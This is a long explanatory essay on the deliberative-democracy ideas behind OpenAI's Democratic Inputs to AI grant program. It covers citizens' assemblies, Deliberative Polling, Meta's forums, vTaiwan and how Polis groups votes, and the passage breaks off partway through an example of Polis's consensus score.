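# The deliberative democracy ideas behind OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program

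## The grant call and the democratic ideas it names

On 25 May 2023, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a grant program called Democratic Inputs to AI. Its nonprofit offered ten $100,000 grants to teams that would build and test a democratic process for deciding the rules AI systems follow. The program drew on deliberative democracy, the view that collective decisions gain legitimacy from reasoned discussion among the people they affect, not from voting alone. Theorists have worked on this view for about half a century, and governments and activists have tried it in assemblies and online consultations. OpenAI wanted to know whether similar methods could guide the behavior of a commercial product.

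OpenAI's call, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), lists eight sample questions, including the following three. When a user asks about a public figure's views, should an assistant stay neutral, refuse to answer, or provide sources? When someone asks an image generator for "a CEO" or "a nurse", should the people shown vary or look alike? Should answers about women's rights or LGBTQ rights change with the user's location? OpenAI preferred questions that needed more than a yes or no answer. It limited the call to model behavior so that it could run A/B tests, which compare a model that follows a recommended policy with one that does not. It acknowledged that this left out other matters, such as the economic effects of AI and the distribution of its benefits.

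The political scientist Henry Farrell argued in *There's a model for democratizing AI*, an essay from late 2023, that OpenAI had handed over the awkward judgments it did not want to make itself and kept back anything that touched its profits. That is a little too strong, since the list also includes questions about whether assistants should give medical, financial or legal advice or offer emotional support, and both affect what the company can sell. But Farrell is right that no question on the list concerns who gains from the technology.

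### OpenAI's definition of a democratic process

OpenAI defined a democratic process by three features: a "broadly representative group of people" takes part, its members exchange opinions and hold "deliberative discussions", and they decide on an outcome through "a transparent decision making process". OpenAI attached a footnote to each feature, but the footnotes leave much unspecified.

OpenAI allowed for groups that did not mirror the population. It suggested that a question about a minority might call for extra members of that minority, and one about children might call for educators and psychologists. So "representative" can mean that a group has the same proportions as the public, or that it includes more of the people with the most at stake or the most knowledge. A designer often has to choose between the two, because adding psychologists, for example, makes the group less like the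 public.

OpenAI described deliberation as a process that draws out opinions, helps people understand one another, and leads them to reconsider. In a well-designed discussion, it said, every side understands the arguments, and those arguments rest on people's values rather than "superficial misunderstandings". OpenAI defined success as more consensus, a deeper understanding of the differences, or both.

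OpenAI listed several ways to make the decision itself: elected representatives, majority voting, liquid democracy (in which people vote directly or pass their vote to someone they trust) and sortition (choosing decision-makers by lottery). Sortition is an odd item in this list because a lottery only selects the decision-makers, who, like jurors, must still vote or agree.

### Adding up preferences and forming them

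OpenAI's account of discussion is close to the one scholars use. Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, define deliberation as "mutual communication that involves weighing and reflecting on preferences, values and interests" in matters of common concern. They contrast deliberative democracy with aggregative democracy, which normally works by counting votes.

An aggregative procedure combines what people already want. Suppose a company polls 1,000 users on whether its assistant may give medical advice, and 600 say no, so the answer is no. In a deliberative procedure, the same people would first hear from a doctor whose patients followed bad advice and from someone who lives four hours from a clinic. They would then explain their views to one another before deciding. The number saying no might change, or the group might arrive at a rule that the poll didn't offer.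 A vote may still come at the end. Bächtiger and colleagues stress that the two kinds of democracy differ as concepts but usually work together in practice, with discussion clarifying what is at issue and voting settling any conflict that remains.

The two halves of this picture have long belonged to different scholars. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, observes that normative political theorists treat reasoned discussion as essential to democracy, while formal theorists have concentrated on how to combine individual preferences into collective ones. The formal work shows why adding up can fail. Take OpenAI's question about public figures, with its three options, and three voters:

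- Ana prefers neutrality to refusal, and refusal to sources.
- Ben prefers refusal to sources, and sources to neutrality.
- Chloe prefers sources to neutrality, and neutrality to refusal.

Neutrality beats refusal, refusal beats sources, and sources beat neutrality, each by two votes to one. These majorities form a cycle, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the winner. Discussion can sometimes break the cycle. If the three come to see the options as points on one scale, from saying least (refusal) through neutrality to saying most (sources), Ben has a reason to rank neutrality above sources, since it is closer to refusal, Ben's first choice. Neutrality then beats each rival by two to one. This requires the three to agree only on the scale, though discussion may not lead them to do so.

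Jürgen Habermas and Joshua Cohen gave the deliberative view much of its modern form. In a 1962 book on the history of the public sphere, Habermas described an ideal of debate in which only the better argument carries authority and participants work toward consensus. In 1989, Cohen turned a related idea into a test of legitimacy, under which a decision is legitimate if free and equal people could agree to it after reasoning together. Peter's *Deliberative democracy* quotes Cohen's picture of an association that justifies its terms "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". Both philosophers accepted that deliberation might not end in agreement. Cohen wrote that even under ideal conditions people may find no reasons that persuade everyone, and that they should then vote under some form of majority rule. Habermas later allowed for fair bargaining where interests truly conflict.

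Other theorists objected that this sounded like a university seminar. People with less formal education, or from groups with less power, may make their case better through a story or personal account than through an argument. Bächtiger and colleagues report that most deliberative theorists have accepted this point and now speak of "relevant considerations" instead of "reasons". Theorists have also dropped the early demand for equal influence, since a good argument should influence people more than a bad one. They now ask for an equal opportunity to influence, which is hard to provide when some participants have far more education or confidence than others.

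Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, political scientists who study voters, raise a more basic doubt. They argue that group identity and party loyalty drive voting more than opinions on issues do, and they dismiss deliberative democracy as irrelevant to national politics. Bächtiger and colleagues reply that the theory is a standard to aim for, not a description of how politics works now. This defends the ideal, but an organization that wants to rely on public judgment needs to know whether ordinary people reason well when given time and information, which only trials can show.

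### Choosing a small group by lottery

Millions of users cannot hold one conversation, so practitioners usually convene a mini-public, a group chosen by lottery to resemble a population, which meets to learn about an issue and discuss it. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several days or weekends and votes on joint recommendations. The lottery is meant to limit self-selection, because an open invitation to discuss AI mostly attracts people who already care about AI.

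A lottery alone does not guarantee a group that matches the population. If one adult in five is over 65, a random draw of 100 people will include 20 of them on average, but about one draw in thirty will include fewer than 12 or more than 28. Refusals can also skew the group. If people over 65 accept invitations twice as often as everyone else, they will fill about 33 seats instead of 20. Organizers therefore use stratified sampling, a lottery balanced to match the population on traits such as age, sex and region. In this example, they would draw 20 members from the volunteers over 65 and 80 from the rest.

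Stratified sampling corrects only for the traits that the organizers think to measure, so a sample can match the census on age and region and still favor the company's product. OpenAI's review of the funded projects, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), reports that some teams found the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and that the more optimistic people were also more supportive of how AI models behave.

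### Where the ideas came from

The nine inspirations OpenAI named in the call come from more than one school of thought. DemocracyNext promotes citizens' assemblies. Platform Assemblies are technology researcher Aviv Ovadya's proposal to have such assemblies decide technology companies' policies. Polis (written "pol.is" in the call) is open-source software that lets people vote on one another's short statements and maps groups of like-minded voters. Collective Response Systems is Ovadya's broader term for such tools. People Powered supports participatory budgeting and similar schemes, MetaGov studies how online communities govern themselves, and RadicalxChange promotes voting rules that take into account how strongly people feel.

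The other two are Wikipedia and Twitter's Community Notes. Wikipedia's editors argue, often at length, but they are volunteers, and nobody checks whether they resemble the encyclopedia's readers. Community Notes displays a user's correction beneath a post when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful, but the raters don't have to discuss it with each other.

OpenAI also announced a partnership with the Collective Intelligence Project, which Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang had founded earlier in 2023. They planned to run "alignment assemblies" together, which *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) describes as gatherings where varied participants discuss their needs, hopes and fears about AI. In the first pilot, in June 2023, members of the US public used an online survey tool to rank the risks that worried them most.

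A place on the list shows only that OpenAI knew of an approach and liked it. The evidence for Polis is stronger. The journalist Billy Perrigo reports in TIME's *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* (2024) that Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, met seven OpenAI employees at the company's San Francisco office in early May 2023, about three weeks before the call. One was Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, who wanted Megill's help and is the first author listed on the call. As TIME summarized Megill's view, democratic systems often fail to reflect what people want because voters must fit their many beliefs into one vote every few years.

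OpenAI also based its only worked example on Polis. In the example, whose figures are invented, a participant discusses with ChatGPT how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes. The participant rejects a ban on personalizing answers about alcohol and drugs, and ChatGPT groups them with 236,031 people who favor individual choice, against 112,043 who want limits. It then invites them to write something both groups could accept. Their proposal, to apply different standards to content for children, wins 95% agreement. The participant talks only to ChatGPT and sees other people's opinions as statements and totals. This fits the part of OpenAI's definition about understanding other views, but it is a thin version of the mutual communication that Bächtiger and colleagues have in mind.

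Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, examined the call and the ten teams' reports and spoke or wrote to members of several teams. They concluded that almost all the projects were variations on Polis and thought the call's directions were the likely reason. They also traced the program to talks between OpenAI and Polis, but their source was the TIME article, so this is not independent confirmation.

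Three outside advisers link the call to particular bodies of thought. A Japanese translation, *【和訳】AIのルールはどのように決めるべきなのか* (2023), published online two days after the announcement, lists the members of the application advisory committee as Megill, Ovadya, and Hélène Landemore, a Yale political scientist who argues for giving power to randomly selected citizens. A January 2024 VentureBeat article also identifies Landemore as an adviser to the program. OpenAI later reported that a joint committee of employees and outside experts in democratic governance picked the ten teams from nearly 1,000 applications. It thanked all three advisers again but did not say who sat on that committee.

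The longer list of people OpenAI thanked in the call is poor evidence of which ideas it adopted. The list includes Siddarth and Huang, and Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist who has worked on fair lotteries for citizens' assemblies. It also includes Margaret Levi, who co-wrote a study of a dockworkers' union that Farrell uses to argue that democracy needs organized groups, but unions and parties have no role in OpenAI's definition.

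Some ideas were already in circulation before the call. *Democratising AI* (2023), published two months earlier, suggested that AI companies could delegate decisions to a "microcosm" of the affected population, and that conflicting outside pressures would often give them a motive to do so. The call does not mention James Fishkin, who surveys random samples of people before and after informed discussion. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) cites Fishkin for the kind of deliberative process its authors have in mind for AI, which shows that people in this field read Fishkin but not that OpenAI's authors did. The call also does not mention vTaiwan, a Taiwanese consultation process that used Polis alongside meetings. vTaiwan joined the program later, when it won one of the ten grants together with the British policy institute Chatham House.

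### Who takes part, how deeply, and who is bound

These approaches differ on who should take part, how deeply they should discuss the issues, and whom the result should bind. An open website can admit anyone, while a lottery admits a few people chosen at random. A Polis user may spend minutes voting on statements, whereas an assembly member may spend several weekends listening to experts and debating.

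People at OpenAI leaned different ways on how deep public deliberation should go. Tyna Eloundou, who co-wrote the call, told VentureBeat that citizens' assemblies were the "closest modern corollary" to what the company was attempting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told Perrigo in November 2023 that AI made "mass-scale direct democracy" possible, because it "can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences". Altman's remark treats preferences as something people already have and a machine can collect, whereas citizens' assemblies are a method for changing them through discussion.

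The sharpest dispute is over whether the process should bind OpenAI. OpenAI said that the first experiments were not meant to bind its decisions, at least for now. It also warned applicants to guard against "participation washing", the use of public consultation to make a decision look legitimate without giving the public influence over it. Moats and Ganguly quote Marci Harris of the civic technology group POPVOX, who held that a process without binding force is not democratic and amounts to "market research". Farrell went further and doubted that any process could be democratic while OpenAI set the agenda. Farrell thought a better model was the Hollywood actors' union, which had just won terms on AI from the film studios by going on strike.

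A pilot that tests methods can be worth running even if it binds nobody, and OpenAI did say it cared more about the process than the answers. But that argument justifies only the pilot. Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) have since called for a citizens' assembly on how fast AI should advance, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They want the assembly to be independent of both the AI laboratories and national governments.

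## Random samples that deliberate: citizens' assemblies, Deliberative Polling and Landemore's case

Organizers of a citizens' assembly usually draw the members by lottery, bring in experts and advocates to teach them about the issue, have facilitators lead small-group discussions, and then ask the members to vote on recommendations. Supporters most often point to Ireland, where an assembly that sat from 2016 to 2018 helped end a near-total ban on abortion.

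### Ireland's assembly on abortion

Ireland's abortion ban rested on the Eighth Amendment, which voters added to the constitution in 1983 to give the unborn the same right to life as the mother. Only another referendum could remove it. The government put the question to a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members and a chair, the judge Mary Laffoy. According to Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026), the organizers chose members at random, matched them broadly to the census on age, gender, social class and region, and accepted only people who could vote in a referendum. An earlier Irish convention had included politicians alongside citizens, but this assembly did not.

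The members spent five weekends on abortion, hearing and questioning legal and medical witnesses. As the Council of Europe explains, they could only advise. Their recommendations went to a parliamentary committee, which would then make its own recommendation to the government. In April 2017 they voted in a series of ballots:

- 87% opposed keeping the amendment in full, as the news site The Journal reported.
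- They voted 50 to 39 to replace or amend it instead of repealing it outright, according to The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*.
- They chose to let parliament write the law on abortion, instead of fixing the details in the constitution.
- 64% favored allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. The majority's time limit for this was 12 weeks, with later limits for specified reasons.

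The 50–39 vote confused people who had campaigned for repeal, because the same members later recommended a liberal law. I-CONnect's *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly* traces some of the confusion to the order of the ballots. Members had to choose between repeal and replacement before they voted on what a replacement should contain.

The parliamentary committee recommended a referendum, and in May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to replace the amendment with a sentence allowing parliament to regulate abortion. This was close to what the Assembly had asked for.

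*Citizens' Assembly behind Irish abortion referendum*, by the British public participation charity Involve, compares the Assembly's 64% with the referendum's 66.4% and with a May 2017 poll in which 23% of the public wanted abortion to be legal in all circumstances. It concludes that the Assembly's members were closer to the country than some had thought. That is probably right, but the figures are less comparable than they look because they come from three different questions. Someone who wanted abortion to be legal only after rape would have said no to the pollster but could still have voted for repeal.

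### France's climate convention

President Emmanuel Macron made a much bigger promise to a French assembly. He asked 150 randomly selected people to work out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 40% by 2030, and promised to send their proposals "unfiltered" to parliament or a referendum. One member, a 27-year-old from Paris, told the German broadcaster DW that the text message invitation had looked like a joke.

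The Citizens' Convention for Climate met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and approved 149 measures. Macron accepted 146 and rejected the other three, which included a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. But DW reported that the climate bill the government then sent to parliament contained fewer than half of the proposals. *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* later gave a more favourable count, finding that the government had carried out 20% of the recommendations as written and another 51% in modified form. The government preferred measures that offered incentives to those that imposed rules.

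Much depends on what "modified" covers. The convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train took less than four hours, and the law that passed set the limit at two and a half. A minister could count that as adoption even though a member of the convention might call it a defeat. The political scientist Dimitri Courant, in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (2021), describes the episode as the state making a promise it could not keep. Ireland's government had promised only to listen, but its Assembly got more of what it asked for than the French convention did.

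The French design had another weakness. *Deliberating on Climate Action* (2021), based on direct observation of the debates, reports a strong push for consensus that left members little room to express dissent. Technical and legal experts also played a large part in the work. The long list of approved measures may therefore make the 150 members look more united than they were.

### Deliberative Polling

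James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, devised Deliberative Polling in 1988. It avoids this pressure by not asking the group to agree on anything. It is meant to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* counts more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

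Researchers begin by surveying a random sample. They give participants briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory committee of people with different views has checked for balance. The participants then meet, usually for a weekend, and researchers randomly assign them to small groups with moderators who don't share their own opinions. Each group agrees on questions to put to panels of experts who disagree with one another, but the group doesn't have to agree on answers. At the end, participants fill in the original questionnaire again in private. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without the briefing or discussion, which helps researchers separate the effect of the event from that of news during the same period.

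A citizens' assembly produces recommendations, while a Deliberative Poll produces two sets of survey results and the difference between them. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that private questionnaires free people from "social pressure to go along with the crowd". But the questionnaires only let participants rate proposals that someone else has written. A Deliberative Poll could have measured support for a rule on short flights, but it could not have come up with one, as the French convention did.

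The best-known recent example is America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas, and all but three of them finished. They discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 answered the same questions from home. The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized between the parties, and the largest shifts on these were dramatic:

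| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Accept fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

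Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. On a 0-to-100 scale, Democrats' feelings toward Republicans warmed by 13 points and Republicans' feelings toward Democrats by 14, while the control group barely changed. This counts against Achen and Bartels's doubts about voters, since participants gave up some of their party's favorite policies after four days of deliberation.

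Information alone would probably not have had this effect. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who received the information without deliberating changed their opinions little or not at all.

When Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again in July 2020, however, the participants had moved most of the way back to their old policy views, and the long-term effect seemed to vanish compared with the control group (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). Yet shortly before the 2020 election, the participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, against about 4 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues credit the weekend with making people more politically engaged, though that is a very large effect for one weekend to have on voting a year later.

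They also argue that the return to old views does not matter if the purpose is consultation, because the sponsor wants to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. This is reasonable up to a point, but it partly supports Achen and Bartels, since the participants' better judgment seems to have needed conditions that ordinary political life does not provide.

### Meta's Community Forums

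Meta was already using Fishkin's method when OpenAI announced its grants. In December 2022 it worked with Stanford and the Behavioral Insights Team, a British consultancy, on a forum about bullying in virtual reality. Meta had planned for nearly 6,000 participants. Its page on the forum lists a final sample of 6,488 people from 32 countries, while Stanford's announcement, *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll®*, lists "more than 6,300" participants speaking 23 languages.

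The participants weighed privacy against safety in members-only virtual spaces. Support for giving the platform's owner access to video from those spaces rose from 59% to 71%, but only 43% wanted to remove spaces where bullying kept happening, even after the discussions. Participants also gained about ten percentage points on a test of nine factual questions.

Meta held its next forum in October 2023, on how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with 1,108 more people in control groups. One of the 38 proposals would have let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. Opposition rose in all four countries, from 36% to 52% in the United States and from 49% to 62% in Germany. By the end, at least 78% in every country supported a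 version in which users were informed and could delete their history.

The forum also considered whether a chatbot should draw on the views of organizations in the user's own country, which is close to OpenAI's question about whether answers on women's rights should vary with a user's location. By the end, majorities in all four countries said it should, unless those views conflicted with basic human rights or marginalized some groups. No country still had a majority in favor of using such views regardless of the organizations' human rights records. In Brazil, support for doing so fell from 54% to 44%. This answer is usable, and it is more specific than a poll offering only "same everywhere" or "adapt to the country" could have produced.

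There is reason to doubt Chang and colleagues' claim that the participants were highly representative. The polling company YouGov recruited them from panels that people sign up for. It interviewed about 16,300 people, a third of whom were interested, and 39% of those it then invited took part. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, whereas a Pew Research Center survey in February 2024 found that only 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT. Weighting the results for age, gender and education does not correct for this difference. The problem is less serious than it could have been because users and nonusers generally held similar views.

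Later forums have covered newer AI products. In October 2024, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found that participants' opposition to glasses that control when they record rose from 55% to 73%. Support for having no rules on the use of AI glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%.

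In all of the Meta forums on AI, more participants thought AI was good for their lives after deliberating than before. In the November 2025 forum, the share rose from 38% to 47%. Participants may have learned something that reassured them, but Meta, which has a commercial interest in AI, also chose the subject, so it is fair to ask whether a different sponsor would have got the same result. Americans seem to have become less positive about AI over time, since in 2023 the share rose from 50% to 54%.

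Other companies have since joined in. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. The forum involved Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, but not OpenAI. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but more wary about medicine and finance, where they wanted safeguards such as approving an action before the agent completes it.

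Such groups have also considered how governments should regulate and use AI. In October 2025, Stanford asked 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado to consider Colorado's AI law, according to *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

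### Landemore's case for lotteries

Fishkin mostly proposes using random samples to inform the people in power. In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore instead proposes giving power to assemblies of roughly 150 to 1,000 people chosen by lottery. These assemblies could set agendas and make laws, and could sit for anything from a few days to a few years. Online platforms and other forums would connect them to everyone else.

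Landemore argues that voters tend to choose people who stand out, which takes confidence, connections and often money. Even free elections can therefore produce a parliament of lawyers. She considers representation democratic when everyone has an equal chance to be a representative, which is true of a lottery but not an election. A lottery should also produce an assembly that looks more like the population, including shy people and people who would never think of running.

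An equal chance of being selected can still be very small. With a single national assembly of 500 new members each year, an American adult could expect to wait about half a million years for a turn. The argument is therefore stronger with many assemblies, local as well as national. Landemore also distinguishes being democratic from being legitimate, and thinks a majority of citizens would have to authorize such a system.

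Landemore's other argument is that such a group would make better decisions. It relies on a mathematical result, often summarized as "diversity trumps ability", that the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published in 2004. In their model, a group searches for the best solution to a problem. Each member can improve some solutions but gets stuck on others, and when one gets stuck, another takes over.

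Suppose there are four draft policies, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. An expert can turn draft 1 or draft 2 into draft 3, but can't improve draft 3. A novice can't improve drafts 1 or 2, but can turn draft 3 into draft 4. Averaged over the four starting points, the expert scores 3.25 alone and the novice 2.75. Ten identical experts still score 3.25, because they all get stuck on draft 3. An expert and a novice working together always reach draft 4.

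Hong and Page proved a general version of this. They assumed that no member can solve the problem from every starting point, that someone can improve any solution short of the best, and that one type of solver is better on average than the rest. Under these assumptions, if the pool of candidates is large enough, a randomly chosen group of a suitable size will almost surely outperform an equally large group of the best individuals. The best individuals in a huge pool are nearly identical, so they get stuck in the same places, while members of a random group get stuck in different ones.

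The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in a 2014 article in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* that the theorem is trivial because its assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. If somebody can always improve on an imperfect solution, then a group with enough kinds of people will reach the best one, and a group of clones will not. But real experts differ from one another. A panel with a doctor, a lawyer and an engineer is both able and diverse, and the theorem is no reason to prefer a random group to that panel.

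Landemore replies that nobody knows in advance which perspectives a political question will need. A panel of experts suits a clearly defined problem, but a legislature faces an open-ended series of problems, and a random sample is the safest choice when those problems can't be predicted. This argument is plausible, but it relies on uncertainty, and the theorem adds little to it.

A bigger problem is that everyone in the model agrees on which solution is better once they see it. That is realistic for a question such as why users misread a chatbot's medical advice, but not for whether a chatbot should stay neutral about a politician, where people disagree about what a good answer would be. The trials in America in One Room and Meta's forums show that people will change their minds in response to arguments, and sometimes that they learn facts. They don't show whether people's conclusions are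 right, because nobody has a set of correct answers to compare them with.

### Lafont's objection: blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont supports deliberative democracy but opposes giving mini-publics the power to decide. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that giving them that power would require everyone else to defer blindly to the participants.

If Ireland had turned its Assembly's recommendations into law without a referendum, a citizen who had not attended would have known that 64% of the members supported abortion without restriction as to reasons after five weekends of evidence. But the citizen could not have known whether hearing that evidence would have led them to agree with the majority. The members' resemblance to the population in age and region would not have settled this, because people of the same age from the same region disagree about abortion.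 The members had also thought harder about the question than everyone else, but the more deliberation changes their opinions, the less they speak for a public that has not deliberated.

One reply is that people already defer to elected politicians, and few voters read the bills that parliaments pass. Lafont answers that voters can choose a party whose aims they share and remove it if it lets them down, whereas nobody can vote out a random sample. Defenders of mini-publics can respond that deference is not blind if the group explains itself. In Oregon, for instance, panels of about two dozen randomly chosen voters have studied ballot measures and written a page of findings and arguments that other voters can read in the official voters' pamphlet and are free to ignore.

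Ireland's referendum met the objection in a similar way, since the Assembly advised and the voters decided. Lafont accepts mini-publics in roles like this, including to challenge majority opinion or alert the public to something it has overlooked. The objection is therefore strongest against Landemore's lawmaking assemblies and weak against Fishkin's polls. It doesn't apply to the first OpenAI experiments either, but only because they weren't binding, which Marci Harris criticized.

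### Farrell and Han's objection: organized publics

Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han, a political scientist who studies how people organize, raise a different objection in *AI and Democratic Publics* (2025). They argue that democracy depends on publics, groups of people who recognize a shared problem and work on it together over time. A sample is not a public in this sense, because its members meet as strangers and go home afterward. They also can't make anyone act on what they said, whereas a union can strike if an employer breaks an agreement and a party can campaign on a broken promise.

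The French case supports them. The government chose among the convention's measures, and the 150 members had little to bargain with. To keep any influence, they had to become an organized group, so they formed an association to press for their proposals.

But organized groups have biases too. They speak for people with the time and money to join them, and most people who use a chatbot belong to no group that could negotiate over it. A lottery can reach those people, and it doesn't have to replace organizations. In Ireland, advocacy groups on both sides addressed the randomly selected Assembly, which helped put the question to a referendum, and then campaigned in that referendum.

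Meta's participants had no such allies. In its overview of the forums, Meta says the 2022 forum contributed directly to one new feature, a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. But Meta chose which findings to act on, and if it had ignored them all, the 6,488 participants could have done very little about it.

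## Open online consultation: vTaiwan and Polis

vTaiwan's organizers tried to involve many more people than a citizens' assembly does, while requiring much less of each person. Anyone could go online and vote on other people's opinions, and officials and interest groups then discussed the results at a public meeting.

### From a protest to a consultation process

In the spring of 2014, protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament for three weeks over a trade bill with mainland China, a protest known as the Sunflower Movement. Audrey Tang, a programmer who supported the protest, recalled in a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs that volunteers livestreamed and facilitated the debates, and that about 20 civil society groups agreed on a set of demands by the end. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, the government minister Jaclyn Tsai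 went to an event that December held by g0v ("gov zero"), a community of civic technologists. Tsai asked them to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy, and they built vTaiwan.

A vTaiwan consultation has four stages. Facilitators define and explain the issue, the public responds online, the main parties meet face to face, and the government drafts a regulation or bill. The organizers try to include every kind of person with a stake in the issue, rather than a sample of the population. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones et al., 2023) calls this aim "voices in the room".

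Uber entered Taiwan in 2013 and was soon in conflict with the taxi industry. Tang has said that vTaiwan's existing process didn't work for Uber because it relied on all the domestic parties turning up and agreeing. So in 2015 the organizers added a survey on Polis and invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and, through social media, the general public.

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), an account by the software's developers, reports that close to 2,000 people took part. About 100 people submitted nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and the software dropped anyone who cast fewer than seven votes, which left 98 statements and 1,238 participants. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation* puts the number of participants at more than 4,500. The developers' figure is probably more accurate, since they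 had the voting data.

The participants formed two groups, one for Uber and one against. Both groups put safety first, thought regulation should be fair and wanted drivers to carry liability insurance. Opponents of Uber rejected the statement that taxi drivers had bad manners but accepted that taxi service could improve. Nearly everyone, even the taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to raise standards.

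The face-to-face meeting took place on 27 August 2015, with almost a hundred people watching online. The transcript on archive.tw (2015) shows that officials from the transport, finance and economic ministries met with Uber's managers, taxi companies and academics. Tang presented six joint recommendations from the survey and admitted that some contradicted one another. A transport official argued that Uber set the prices and dispatched the drivers, so it was running a taxi business in a market that already had too many taxis. The official also said that the rules other countries were adopting resembled Taiwan's taxi rules. Uber's speaker replied that both opinion groups wanted new rules for new services. Both sides could accept that regulation should be fair and still want opposite outcomes.

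The government ratified the points of agreement in May 2016 and loosened its taxi rules, but Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports that this did not settle the conflict. Uber suspended its service for about two months in 2017. Tang says Uber ended up as a registered taxi fleet that doesn't undercut taxi meters, while other taxis no longer have to be yellow and can charge more when demand is high. Rural care workers can also form cooperatives that carry passengers for pay under the same law.

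It is hard to say how much of this came from Polis. *Sorting a Public*, a study of daily data from the Uber consultation, warns that the algorithm's influence is difficult to separate from the effects of the platform's design, its users' behavior and the issue itself. Analysts at the 2015 meeting also reported that the United States had arrived at similar requirements, including oversight, taxes and registration, so Taiwan's government might have reached them without a survey.

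### How Polis turns votes into groups

An organizer starts a Polis conversation with an open question and some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add short statements of their own for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone.

The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people see only some of the statements, so it fills each gap with that statement's average vote. If 60 people agreed with a statement, 30 disagreed and 10 passed, the average is 0.3, which the software enters for everyone who didn't see the statement.

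With 98 statements, each person is a point in a space of 98 dimensions. The software uses a standard technique, principal component analysis, to find the two directions in which people's votes differ most, and draws a flat map from them. In the Uber conversation, the first direction ran from supporters to opponents and captured 22% of the variation in votes. The second mostly reflected attitudes to regulation and captured 6.2%. The map therefore left out more than 70% of the variation. Some of that was noise, and some was probably real disagreement.

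The filled-in averages pull people who voted on few statements toward the middle of the map. To correct for this, the software divides the total number of statements by the number each person voted on, then multiplies that person's distance from the center by the square root of the result. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements is placed twice as far from the center as they would otherwise be.

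Finally, the software groups people who are close together on the map. It places a few centers, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each center to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. It does this for two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the most compact and distinct groups. Because it never tries a single group, it divides participants even when they mostly agree.

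Two papers raise doubts about this procedure. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, points out that principal component analysis was not designed for agree-or-disagree data. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analyzed 119 Polis conversations and recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 of them. The result differed from the published number in 42. Polis updates its groups as votes come in, starting each time from the previous result, so the final groups depend partly on the earlier ones. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are more correct, but the discrepancies make a finding such as "the public divides into two camps" less reliable than it sounds.

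### The group-informed consensus score

Polis ranks statements by how well they do in every group. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement, and then it multiplies the estimates together:

**Score = the product, over all groups, of (agree votes + 1) ÷ (total votes + 2)**

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted, and they keep a handful of early votes from counting too much. Suppose there are two groups, of 80 and 20 people, and everyone votes on two statements:

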